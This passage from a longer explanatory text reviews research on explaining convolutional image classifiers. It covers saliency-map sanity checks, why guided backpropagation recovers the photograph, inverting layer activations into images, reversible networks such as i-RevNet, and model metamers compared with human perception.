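Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such pictures depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the top layer's weights in a trained Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, with random ones, then did the same to each block below in turn until no learned weights remained. After each step, they made new pictures of the same photographs and compared them with the pictures from the trained network. A picture that explains the trained network should change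 a good deal once the learned weights are gone.

The plain gradient changed, but guided backpropagation's pictures did not, even when every weight was random, and the result was the same for the other architectures and datasets in the study. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. The pictures from guided backpropagation remained almost unchanged whichever layer was randomised, so they don't seem to rely on the learned weights at any particular depth.

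Some methods were harder to judge. One multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although many values had changed sign. The correlation between the old and new pixel rankings, with signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Because the outline remained, someone comparing the pictures by eye could easily conclude that little had changed.

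In another test, the team shuffled the training labels so the networks could only memorise them. These networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on training images but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues compare this behaviour to that of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in an image and needs no training. The methods whose output looked most like an edge detector's were also the least sensitive to random weights.

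### Why guided backpropagation recovers the photograph

Nie and colleagues had offered a mathematical explanation a few months earlier. They analysed a small network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. In such a network, the backward picture is a sum of filters, each placed over a patch of the photograph and multiplied by a coefficient from the fully connected layer.

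Filters and patches can be pictured as arrows. A filter responds positively to a patch if their arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. In two dimensions, arrows of length one with random directions average to zero, but those within 90 degrees of the patch average to an arrow of length 2/π, or about 0.64, that points along the patch. So adding up many random filters that responded positively to a patch recovers the patch, up to scale.

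Guided backpropagation computes this kind of sum. Its forward condition keeps only the filters that responded, and its backward condition keeps only positive coefficients. With enough filters, the picture approaches the photograph, whichever category the signal started from. The plain gradient also uses only filters that responded, but about half of its coefficients are negative, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise. A deconvnet without pooling has positive coefficients but includes filters that didn't respond, so it also produces noise.

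With max-pooling, the deconvnet begins to recover the photograph as well. The largest activation in a pooling window is usually positive, so the switches select filters that responded. The selection is imperfect, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd texture in the deconvnet's pictures.

The theory guarantees an error below 0.1 with roughly a thousand 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, and larger filters require more. AlexNet's conv1 has only 96 filters, and they are much larger. But the guarantee is conservative. The junco was still recognisable in guided pictures from a fully random Inception v3, so a recognisable picture evidently requires less than the theorem assumes. Nie and colleagues also extend the argument to random networks with more layers, where extra depth barely changes the behaviour. The argument does not apply directly to trained weights, which aren't independent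 random numbers, so the evidence for trained networks is the tabby experiment.

### Objections to the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the test because other factors can obscure the causal effect of the weights on the picture. In a photograph of a bird against a plain sky, for instance, nearly every edge belongs to the bird. A trained network and a random one might both highlight it, for different reasons, and the test would count the similarity against the method. On tasks meant to remove such confounding, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well. The paper also notes growing evidence that random networks with modern architectures are quite capable, so a random network can't be treated as a baseline with no ability.

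The test's results also depend on how the weights are randomized and which measure is used. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods and confirmed that those that leave gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights. But one of its quality scores behaved differently depending on how the random weights were generated. The rank correlation was close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized and stayed there, so it could not show how much each further layer mattered. In the original study, Grad-CAM counts as passing, although on one measure, structural similarity, its heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's pictures did.

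The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition that even a naive method should satisfy, and describes guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector. Given the 2021 results, that description is a little strong if it rests on random weights alone. The tabby experiment is harder to dismiss because it used a trained network throughout. A method that produces nearly the same image for every category can't explain why the network chose one of them.

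### Correcting the gradient with two trained numbers per channel

Two 2026 preprints by Kaixiang Shu, an independent researcher, keep the true gradient and correct it during the backward pass. Neither has been peer reviewed.

Part of the noise in a plain gradient comes from stride. When a layer has a stride of two, its backward pass puts values at every second position and zeros in between, and the filters may smooth these gaps unevenly. The picture then has a periodic pattern that has nothing to do with the photograph. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, inserts a correction at the boundaries between the network's stages, where the resolution changes, and after the signal reaches the pixels. ("Adjoint" is the mathematical name for the transposed operation that backpropagation applies.)

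The signal starts as one channel's whole feature map, with all other channels at zero. At each boundary, the method takes every channel v of the backward signal and computes

v′ = γ · (v − mean of v) / (standard deviation of v) + β

The trained numbers γ and β are the same at every position, so they can change contrast and brightness but can't add shapes. Spatial detail has to come from the network's gradients. Training adjusts γ and β until the pictures from all the channels in the deepest stage, weighted by how active each channel is, add up to something close to the photograph. The classifier stays fixed, and the same γ and β then work for the shallower stages.

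Shu tested four convolutional networks on ImageNet and scored the pictures by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The corrected pictures scored 0.35 to 0.43, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the plain gradient. A decoder trained to reconstruct the photograph from the activations alone scored 0.12 to 0.19. The comparison with the decoder favors the corrected method, because that method computes its gradients at the same photograph it is meant to reproduce.

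The layout of the scene remained visible at every stage. Pictures from the first stage had fine detail, while those from the deepest were coarser, and some regions that mattered little for the category looked faded. Even individual channels in the deepest stage each gave a picture of the whole scene, including the background. For each photograph, a single pattern shared across the channels' pictures accounted for an average of 77 per cent of their energy in one network and 96 per cent in another. Shu concludes that deep channels share an image of the scene, with smaller differences between them, and calls this organisation holographic.

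This is hard to reconcile with deep maps that are zero nearly everywhere. The correction may be part of the reason, because subtracting the mean and adding β usually makes zero values nonzero, so the signal spreads to positions where the channel had no activation. The gradients then carry it down to the corresponding parts of the photograph. The shared picture could therefore reflect the earlier layers' response to the photograph more than anything in the deep channels.

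Shu's controls show that the correction must be trained. With untrained corrections, structural similarity on photographs of birds fell from 0.378 to 0.014, and random values of γ and β did no better. But the classifier was intact in both cases. Randomising the classifier, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would test more directly whether the pictures reflect what it has learned.

An experiment that removed channels gives better evidence that the differences between their pictures are meaningful. Shu measured how much of each channel's picture fell on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed channels in order of that share and recorded the probability that the network gave to "Birman" on all test photographs of the breed. With 70 per cent of the channels gone, the probability was 0.61 when those with the most tail were removed first, 0.88 when those with the least were removed first, and 0.83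 when channels were removed at random. The ranking came from one region of one cat, so the test is modest, but a ranking unrelated to the channels' function would probably not produce that gap.

### Estimating the earlier layer instead of measuring sensitivity

The other preprint starts from a more basic problem, which is that a gradient measures how sensitive an activation is to the previous layer but doesn't estimate what that layer's activations were.

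Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 10, so an input of 0.3 gives an output of 3. Sending that 3 back through the gradient multiplies it by 10 again, which gives 30, but recovering the input requires dividing by 10. For layers with many inputs and outputs, the gradient acts as an inverse only if the layer neither stretches nor shrinks the signals it lets through. The deconvnet has the same problem, because it also reuses the forward weights on the way back.

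Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, repairs the signal with Wiener maps. A Wiener map is a linear estimate of a hidden quantity from an observed one, based on how the two have varied together in the past. Here the observed quantity is the backward signal r and the hidden one is the earlier activation h. With a single channel, the map is a single number:

g = average of (h · r) / (average of r² + λ)

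The small constant λ keeps the division stable. In the example, r is always 100 times h, so if λ is negligible, g is 1/100, and it turns the 30 back into 0.3. With many channels, g becomes a matrix G that can combine them:

G = S_hr (S_rr + λI)⁻¹

S_hr and S_rr are the corresponding averages for every pair of channels, and I is the identity matrix. The method first splits each map into spatial frequencies, from broad shading to fine texture, then fits a separate matrix for each frequency. The fitting takes one calculation over a few thousand photographs, with no iterative training.

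The matrix is the same for every photograph, but the network's gradients differ between photographs, so the estimate contains some error. A second Wiener map corrects part of it. The method passes the estimate forward through the local gradient and compares the result with the activations it started from. The second map then uses the mismatch to predict what the first one missed. The method repeats this at each boundary until it reaches the pixels. Shu calls this source-grounded inversion because every gradient comes from the source, the photograph that produced the activations.

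The table gives the results for ResNet-18, averaged over 1,024 ImageNet photographs. The score is the cosine similarity between the picture and the photograph. It is 1 if they differ only in overall scale and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | Similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0002 |
| One map straight from the deep layer to pixels | 0.072 |
| A chain of first maps | 0.901 |
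| The same chain with the second correction | 0.938 |

In ResNet-50, similarity was between 0.928 and 0.945 at all four depths tested. Depth had a clearer effect in a vision transformer, which divided the image into 49 patches. Shu traced single patches back to pixels and measured how much of each resulting picture's intensity fell on the same patch of the image. The share was 42 per cent from layer 2, 14 per cent from layer 8 and 6.5 per cent from layer 14, so the signal from a deep patch spreads over much of the image.

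The near-constant scores in ResNet-50 look odd, given how much detail the deeper layers lose, but a control on ResNet-18 suggests an explanation. Shu took the deep activations for photograph A and sent them back with the gradients from photograph B. The resulting picture had a similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A. Swapping the photographs' roles gave a picture of A. Almost everything recognisable came from the photograph that supplied the gradients, and very little from the activations the method was meant to trace. The gradients at B contain the pattern of ReLUs that B switched on and the positions its max-pooling selected, the same kind of information the deconvnet takes from its switches.

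Shu doesn't regard this as a failure, because the preprint's definition requires the picture to trace a feature through the particular computation that produced it, not to resemble the photograph. The activations do have some influence on the picture. If they are all zero, the picture is blank, and different channels give different pictures of the same photograph, with an average similarity of 0.497 in ResNet-18. Shu also removed selected groups of channels, which affected the network's predictions more than random removal did in all 48 settings. But Shu selected the groups using activations and gradients, not the pictures, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the pictures are accurate.

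Because of the swap, a sharp picture from a deep layer may not be something the layer has stored. To find out how much of a photograph a layer's activations contain, one has to reconstruct the photograph from them without using the original.

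## How much of the image can be recovered from each layer?

Inversion means reconstructing a photograph from one layer's activations alone. Source-grounded and adjoint inversion do not meet this definition because they also use gradients from the original photograph.

### Why there are many answers

An image that produces a given set of activations is a pre-image of those activations, and there are usually many. A max-pooling window that contains 3, 1 and 2 outputs 3, as does any other window whose largest value is 3. Similarly, the ReLU turns every negative value into zero.

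The size of each layer shows roughly where a network has to lose information about the image. AlexNet's input has 154,587 numbers. Conv1 produces 290,400, more than enough to hold the whole image, but the first pooling step leaves only 69,984. Conv2 increases the count again but doesn't restore what pooling removed. Conv5 has 43,264 numbers, pool5 has 9,216 and fc8 has 1,000. If pixel values can vary continuously, a network can't reduce 154,587 numbers to 43,264 without giving some different images the same activations.

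The count doesn't show which images share the same activations. Most grids of 154,587 numbers look like television static, and photographs are a tiny, very regular subset. A layer could therefore give a photograph the same activations as countless patterns of static and still distinguish it from nearly every other photograph.

### Searching for an image that matches

Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network's activations match the target. In their 2014 paper, they look for the image x that minimises

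‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α · R_α(x) + λ_V · R_V(x)

Φ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, Φ₀ is the set of activations to match, and σ is a constant that scales x to the usual range of a photograph. The first term is the squared distance between the candidate image's activations and Φ₀, divided by the squared magnitude of Φ₀. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the candidate image produces no activation. The algorithm uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the pixels, then takes several hundred small steps to reduce the expression.

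The other two terms are natural-image priors, penalties that push the result towards the statistics of photographs. R_α adds up the sixth power of each pixel's difference from the average. Doubling that difference multiplies its penalty by 64, so this term has little effect on ordinary values but prevents extreme ones.

R_V penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

R_V(x) = Σ [(x_(i,j+1) − x_(i,j))² + (x_(i+1,j) − x_(i,j))²]^(β/2)

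With β = 2, a jump of 8 between two neighbouring pixels adds 64 to the penalty, while the same change spread over four steps of 2 adds 16. The search therefore tends to produce gradual changes, which make edges look washed out. With β = 1, both versions add 8, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the reconstructions then had isolated spikes.

Deeper layers need a stronger prior because their activations leave more of the image for the search to fill in. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the prior for the deepest layers, the reconstructions still matched the activations accurately but barely resembled photographs. In their 2016 paper, they showed pairs of reconstructions made with no prior, a weak one or a strong one to 13 people and asked which picture was easier to understand. Some prior was always better than none, and a strong prior was highly desirable for the deepest layers.

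Neither prior contains any information about particular objects. If a fox's ear appears in the reconstruction, the activations must have supplied it.

### Why the last layer has the lowest error

In the 2014 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 validation photographs, using three strengths of R_V, each ten times the previous one. They measured error as the distance between the activations of the reconstruction and those of the original, divided by the average distance between the activations of two different test photographs. An error of 100 per cent would mean the reconstruction was as far from its original as an unrelated photograph is on average.

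| Layer | Numbers in the layer | Error, weak prior (%) | Error, medium prior (%) | Error, strong prior (%) | Prior chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 290,400 | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 | weak |
| conv2 | 186,624 | 12.4 | 20.0 | 39.7 | weak |
| conv3 | 64,896 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 | medium |
| conv4 | 64,896 | 14.9 | 13.3 | 23.3 | medium |
| conv5 | 43,264 | 12.6 | 15.4 | 25.7 | strong |
| pool5 | 9,216 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 19.0 | strong |
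| fc6 | 4,096 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 18.6 | strong |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 12.8 | 15.4 | 17.1 | strong |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | strong |

They chose the prior for each layer partly by looking at the pictures. With those choices, the error is 10.0 per cent at conv1, 14.4 at conv3, 25.7 at conv5 and 8.5 at fc8.

The high figure for conv5 mostly reflects the change of prior. With the weak prior, its error is only 12.6 per cent, lower than conv4's. A strong prior moves the recovered image away from the best match, which increases the error most in early layers. Conv1's error rises from 10.0 to 40.8 per cent, but fc8's rises only from 5.3 to 8.5, presumably because many smooth images can match fc8's 1,000 numbers.

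The reconstructed images show that the convolutional layers preserve the photograph better than fc8 does, even though fc8 appears best in the table. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers are faithful to the photograph, though increasingly fuzzy with depth. Those from the fully connected layers are arrangements of parts similar to the original's. For example, a flamingo can be reconstructed from fc8 as several flamingos of different sizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe what remains as a sketch of the objects.

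The error measures how closely the search has matched a layer's activations, and it is low at fc8 because there is so little to match. If a layer's only output were the average brightness of the image, a plain grey rectangle of the right shade would have an error of zero, although nothing else about the photograph could be recovered. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose this measure because they want images that differ from the original but have nearly the same activations. The differences show what the layer leaves out.

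A 2016 study reconstructed each of 24 photographs 24 times, starting the search from a different noise pattern each time. Except with the strongest prior, the errors for a given photograph had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points or less, so the versions matched the network's representation about equally well. The images still differed visibly. In VGG-16, reconstructions of a spoonbill from the middle of the conv5 block had slightly different leg positions, and those from fc7 had extra copies of the bird's parts. In a reconstruction of a monkey, an eye was about 20 per cent larger than in the photograph.

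The method can also reconstruct an image from part of a layer. The first few layers of AlexNet have two groups of channels with no connections between them. Reconstructions from one group contained mainly colour and broad shapes, while those from the other contained mainly brightness and sharp edges.

### Decoders that return an average

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet to reconstruct the original photograph from that layer's activations, while keeping AlexNet fixed. Training minimised the squared difference between the pixels of the reconstruction and those of the original, averaged over ImageNet's training photographs.

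The best possible decoder under this rule returns an average:

f(Φ₀) = E[x | Φ(x) = Φ₀]

The decoder returns the average of all the photographs that could have produced the activations, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the activations are equally consistent with a white bar on the left or one on the right. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search would return one of the bars, while the decoder would return both at half brightness. Blur in the decoder's picture therefore marks details that the activations don't determine. Mahendran and Vedaldi object that an average may be less useful than a set of separate pre-images for studying this ambiguity.

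Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the error in pixels and divided it by the average distance between two test photographs. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were close to the originals but lost fine detail with depth. The error roughly doubled between conv5 and fc6. Their conv5 includes the pooling step that follows it, so the representation shrinks from 9,216 numbers to 4,096 between these two layers. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's table, the error over the same step falls from 19.0 to 18.6 per cent. The reconstructed pictures change in the same way at this step in both studies, but only the pixel error shows the change.

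Even from fc8, the pixel error was fairly low because the decoder got the colours and the rough positions of large objects right. Colour and rough contours also survived in the class probabilities, which the network computes from the 1,000 scores in fc8.

Pixel error is also flawed because it favours blur over sharp detail in slightly the wrong place. Dosovitskiy and Brox's later paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), gives the example of a zebra pattern. If a reconstruction has perfect stripes but shifts them by one stripe width, every pixel is wrong, while a plain grey image is only half as far from the original.

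To find out whether the small size of the deep layers caused the losses, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's. This turns the pair into an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and restore it. The autoencoder reconstructed photographs almost perfectly from conv5. So conv5's 9,216 numbers are enough for a good copy, and the ordinary AlexNet loses detail there mainly because it was trained to classify. From the fully connected layers, even the autoencoder's pictures were blurred, though much less than the ordinary AlexNet's.

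Dosovitskiy and Brox got their best reconstructions from conv4. The error from conv1 was surprisingly high, which they attribute to the first layer's stride of four and the pooling after it. Both lose fine detail whatever the weights are. Decoders for deeper layers are affected by the same loss, but they are deeper themselves and can learn a better prior. When the researchers removed the stride, the error fell a great deal.

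### What comes from the features and what from the decoder

A decoder trained on photographs also learns what photographs usually look like. Dosovitskiy and Brox demonstrated this with HOG, a hand-designed set of features that records the directions of edges. They computed the features from greyscale images, so the features contained no colour information, and trained a decoder to produce colour photographs from them. The decoder often made sky, sea and grass the right colour, but in other cases it left areas grey or gave them the wrong colour.

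A blue sky in a reconstruction from fc8 is weak evidence that fc8 contains colour, because the decoder may have learned that skies are usually blue. Dosovitskiy and Brox ran a better test with a photograph of a red apple, which they also recoloured green and blue. If the decoder had given apples their usual colour, it would have got the blue one wrong. It reproduced the colours precisely, so that information must have come from fc8's 1,000 scores.

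Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed images from a network's 1,000 class scores after setting the five highest to zero, and separately after keeping only those five. Removing the top five had little effect on the reconstruction, so the other 995 scores contain most of the information about the image. This may explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from deep layers lost colour and position, although Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders could recover them. A search that stops with an error of several per cent can match the highest scores well and still miss small differences among the others.

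Reconstructions from fc6 depend little on the exact activation values. When Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every non-zero activation with the same positive number, chosen to keep the overall strength unchanged, the reconstructions stayed almost the same. Apart from that number, the decoder received only 4,096 on-or-off values, or 512 bytes. Setting a random half of the activations to zero degraded the reconstructions more. The autoencoder's features were much more sensitive to these changes than AlexNet's, so this on-off code seems to result from training AlexNet to classify.

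Feeding a decoder random activations gives a sense of how much of an image the decoder itself supplies. Dosovitskiy and Brox set each unit independently to a random value from the range it takes for real photographs. The images decoded from conv5 resembled abstract art, while those from the fully connected layers looked somewhat like real scenes.

Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 method makes this problem more serious. It adds a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish real photographs from the decoder's output, and trains the decoder to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A third loss term compares the activations that the photograph and its reconstruction produce in a network such as AlexNet. The reconstructions from fc6 became much sharper, and Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that even class probabilities contain rich texture, colour and position information. The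 apple experiment supports this for colour. It is less clear that the texture comes from the features, because the discriminator rewards any realistic texture, even if it wasn't in the photograph.

Training can also change how much of the image can be recovered from a network, even when the architecture stays the same. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, a 2021 paper on decoders, compares an ordinary AlexNet with one trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to alter the network's output. Reconstructions from the resistant network were more accurate in most of the tests, so depth and size alone do not determine the ordinary AlexNet's reconstruction errors.

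### Recovery from damaged features

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) ask how much a layer's activations can change before the photograph can no longer be recovered from them. They used 64 ImageNet photographs and VGG19, which is related to VGG-16 and has 16 convolutional layers. They added random noise to the activations, then searched for an image whose activations matched the noisy ones.

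They measured the damage by correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the original and damaged activations. A distance of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.3, which by their formula requires noise with about ten times the variance of the activations. They counted a photograph as recovered if its reconstructed pixels correlated above 0.9 with the original. They define the representation size as the largest damage that still allowed recovery.

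The search used a deep image prior, an untrained network that generates the candidate image, and adjusted the network's weights instead of the pixels. The network's structure favours images with some regularity, but it can't supply learned details such as the usual colour of grass because it wasn't trained on any photographs. It can still remove noise, so Onoo and colleagues also added noise directly to the photographs and recovered them with the prior alone.

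| Where the noise was added | Representation size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels (prior alone) | 0.32 | 0.047 |
| conv1_1 | 0.81 | 0.024 |
| conv2_1 | 0.78 | 0.046 |
| conv3_1 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| conv4_1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| conv5_1 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The first layer of each block from conv1 to conv3 tolerates far more noise than the prior could remove on its own. Much of this tolerance probably comes from redundancy. Conv3_1 has 802,816 activations for a photograph of 150,528 values, so each part of the image affects many activations, and independent noise on them partly averages out. Conv5_1 has only 100,352 activations. Onoo and colleagues found that layers with more activations generally had larger representation sizes, although this relationship weakened in the deeper layers.

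Onoo and colleagues present the results as a challenge to the idea that networks progressively discard detail. The table supports their view only up to the middle of VGG19. The value for conv4_1 is barely above that for the prior alone and varies widely between photographs, and the value for conv5_1 is well below the prior's. A low value doesn't prove that the detail is gone, because the search might have failed to find it, but it doesn't support the claim that deep layers preserve detail robustly.

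Images of pure random noise had a representation size of zero in every layer. Onoo and colleagues link this to how well the network has learned a kind of image. The deep image prior offers a simpler explanation, since it discourages random noise. However, they repeated the main experiment on photographs without the prior and report that the findings hold.

### Comparing encoders by their reconstructions

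If the same kind of decoder is trained on two networks, the difference between their reconstructions is more informative than either set alone. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) use this method to compare encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features for other systems to use. The encoders are all vision transformers, so the results don't carry over directly to convolutional classifiers, but the method could.

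Allakhverdov and colleagues mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP learned to match images with captions. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and predict hidden parts of images, among other tasks. For each encoder, they kept the weights fixed and trained a decoder on 115,000 photographs to minimise pixel error.

At an image size of 224 × 224, both encoders produce 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the image contains. Yet SigLIP2's reconstructions were better, at this size and at three larger ones. The count can't explain the difference, which suggests that the training tasks affected how much of the image the features kept. (The training data also differed somewhat, since SigLIP used only the English part of the collection.)

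Allakhverdov and colleagues scored each reconstruction by comparing it with the original using another encoder's features, so a reconstruction can score well if its content is right even when its pixels are inaccurate. They also scaled every feature vector to length one before decoding, which removes any information in the vector's length.

A colour experiment gives better evidence that the decoder uses the features. From 1,024 photographs and copies with red and blue swapped, the team calculated a single matrix that converts the features of an original into those of its copy. When they applied it to the features of new photographs, the decoder produced pictures with the colours swapped. The decoder had been trained without these altered images, so the features, rather than what it had learned about photographs, must have determined the colour, as with the blue apple.

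### A network that keeps the whole image

A network may not need to lose detail to classify well, even if AlexNet's training favours losing it. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) tested this in *i-RevNet* by building a network whose layers can all be reversed exactly, up to the step that produces the category scores.

Each block divides its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = S(b)

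b′ = a + F(b)

F is a small stack of convolutions with ReLUs, and S either leaves its input alone or rearranges it. Reversing the block means undoing S to get b, computing F(b) again and subtracting it from b′ to get a. F doesn't have to be reversible. If a = 5, b = 2, F squares its input and S does nothing, the block outputs 2 and 5 + 4 = 9. The 4 alone wouldn't show whether F's input was 2 or −2, but the block also outputs the 2, so subtracting its square from 9 recovers the 5.

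S replaces the pooling or stride of an ordinary network. It moves each 2 × 2 group of positions into four channels, so the grid shrinks and the number of channels grows, but no values are lost. One version of the network has exactly 150,528 numbers at each of its 300 layers, the same as in its input image.

The table gives the errors on ImageNet. RevNet is an earlier design with similar blocks but ordinary, irreversible downsampling.

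| Network | Error (%) | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24.7 | 26 |
| RevNet | 25.2 | 28 |
| i-RevNet, wider version | 24.7 | 181 |
| i-RevNet, constant size | 26.7 | 29 |

The wider version matches ResNet's accuracy but has about seven times as many weights. The constant-size version has nearly the same number of weights as ResNet and is 2 percentage points less accurate. Jacobsen and colleagues tried few settings and think further engineering could narrow the gap. A network can therefore classify ImageNet well without discarding any of the image in its convolutional layers.

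In i-RevNet, categories become easier to separate with depth, as they do in an ordinary network, even though no information is lost. The rising accuracy of the linear classifiers that Zeiler and Fergus trained on successive layers is therefore not evidence that deeper layers discard the rest of the image.

i-RevNet does discard information at the end. In the constant-size version, averaging over the final 7 × 7 grid reduces 150,528 numbers to 3,072, and the network computes the 1,000 category scores from those. As *PIE* (2021) points out, the network can be reversed only up to its last layer and does not compress the image before then. It shows that losing detail gradually is unnecessary, but not that a network could fit the whole photograph into something as small as fc6.

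The exact inverse is also sensitive to some small changes in the activations. Jacobsen and colleagues found that these can change the reconstructed image a great deal, although rounding errors have little effect. The image can be fully recovered from undamaged activations, but it might not be recoverable with the kind of noise that Onoo and colleagues added to VGG19.

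## Do images that match in a deep layer look alike to people?

If two images produce the same activations in one layer, they also match in every later layer, so the network gives them the same category scores. The layer has lost any differences between the images. Human vision also loses differences. For example, two very different mixtures of light can look like the same yellow. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. A model metamer is an image synthesised to produce nearly the same activations at one layer as a reference image, with no constraint on how it looks. If a classifier ignores the same differences as people do, people should be able to name the object in its metamers.

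### How to make a model metamer

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, record a photograph's activations A at one layer. They then take an image of random noise, which produces activations A′, and adjust its pixels over 24,000 steps to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

Feather and colleagues use an objective close to the first term of Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion objective. They deliberately leave out the natural-image prior, because people might otherwise recognise the result thanks to the prior rather than the activations.

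The search can also fail, so the team set two conditions for using a metamer. Its activations had to match the photograph's more closely than chance would explain, based on a million random pairs of images, and the network had to put it in the same category as the photograph.

### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and truck. Online participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. Participants identified the unaltered photographs correctly close to 90 per cent of the time or more.

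The first experiment tested 22 participants on metamers from five convolutional networks: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual cortex. In AlexNet, for example, the metamers came from each of the five convolutional layers and the three fully connected ones. For all five networks, participants recognised fewer metamers from deeper layers and were near chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified the metamers as reliably as photographs. Five more networks, two of them vision transformers, were trained on larger datasets and showed the same decline. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), had also found that people recognised metamers from early layers but not from deeper ones.

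For most networks, metamers from early layers were easy to recognise because they closely resembled the original photograph. A network that merely copied its input would also pass the test, as Feather and colleagues point out, so failing is more informative than passing.

The team then tried several changes to the networks and to the search.

| Change | Effect on human recognition of the metamers |
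|---|---|
| Training without category labels | Still close to chance at the final layers, though better at intermediate layers for some networks |
| Training on stylised images, which makes a network rely less on texture | No detectable difference |
| Smoothing the maps in AlexNet before shrinking them | Large improvement at intermediate layers, little at the final ones |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement at deep layers, though still worse than photographs |
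| Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's prior to the search, with an ordinary AlexNet | Some improvement, but less than from adversarial training |

Smoothing helps because shrinking a grid without it can cause aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into false coarse ones. The prior makes activations harder to match, a problem already visible in Mahendran and Vedaldi's error table. At the prior's strongest setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first layer matched the photograph's activations well enough to use, so Feather and colleagues weakened the prior in the early layers.

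### One network's metamers are noise to another

Much of the information that a deep layer discards is specific to the individual network. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the others. If classifying photographs required every network to discard information that people use, other networks trained on the same task should still classify the metamers correctly, even when people can't recognise them. However, the other networks generally misclassified metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of the visual networks, the average accuracy of other networks closely followed human accuracy, with a correlation of at least 0.86.

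Each person's vision may have the same kind of peculiarities. Nobody can check this directly, because making a metamer requires access to the system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are inevitable, because adversarial training and reduced aliasing each removed some of them from networks.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this account. It also found that late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognisable. But when the search switched between several convolutional networks every few steps, so that the image had to match in all of them, it could produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers. Matching several networks presumably keeps the peculiarities of any one network out of the image.

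*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) confirms the sharp drop for the last block of ordinary networks, using other networks instead of people to classify the images. But its gradient-free search for images that a network treats as equivalent also found some that were further from the reference photograph than metamers are, yet much easier for the other networks to classify. A metamer search finds one kind of matching image among many, and Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it may not sample them evenly. The noise-like metamers therefore prove that some matching images are unrecognisable, but not that most are.

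### Why a classifier can ignore what people see

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) trace the problem to how classifiers learn. They call a network excessively invariant when its activations stay the same despite a change to the image that matters for the task.

To demonstrate it, they extended i-RevNet, the reversible network described in the previous section, so that its final layer is reversible as well. That layer has as many numbers as the image. The classifier uses 1,000 of them, z_s, as category scores and ignores the rest, z_n. Since the whole network F can run backwards, one can take the scores from one photograph and the ignored numbers from another, and compute

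x = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n)

This gives, without any search, an image that looks like the second photograph but has exactly the same category scores as the first. In one example, a row of images with different contents received identical probabilities for all 1,000 categories.

The network is otherwise an ordinary classifier, with an ImageNet error of 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.7 for VGG-19 and 30.4 for ResNet-18. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in a ResNet-152, but there they had to search for the images by gradient descent, and the scores matched only approximately.

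Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder recovered the colour of an apple in an ordinary photograph from 1,000 scores of the same kind. But scores that distinguish ordinary photographs well can still be the same for many images that aren't ordinary photographs.

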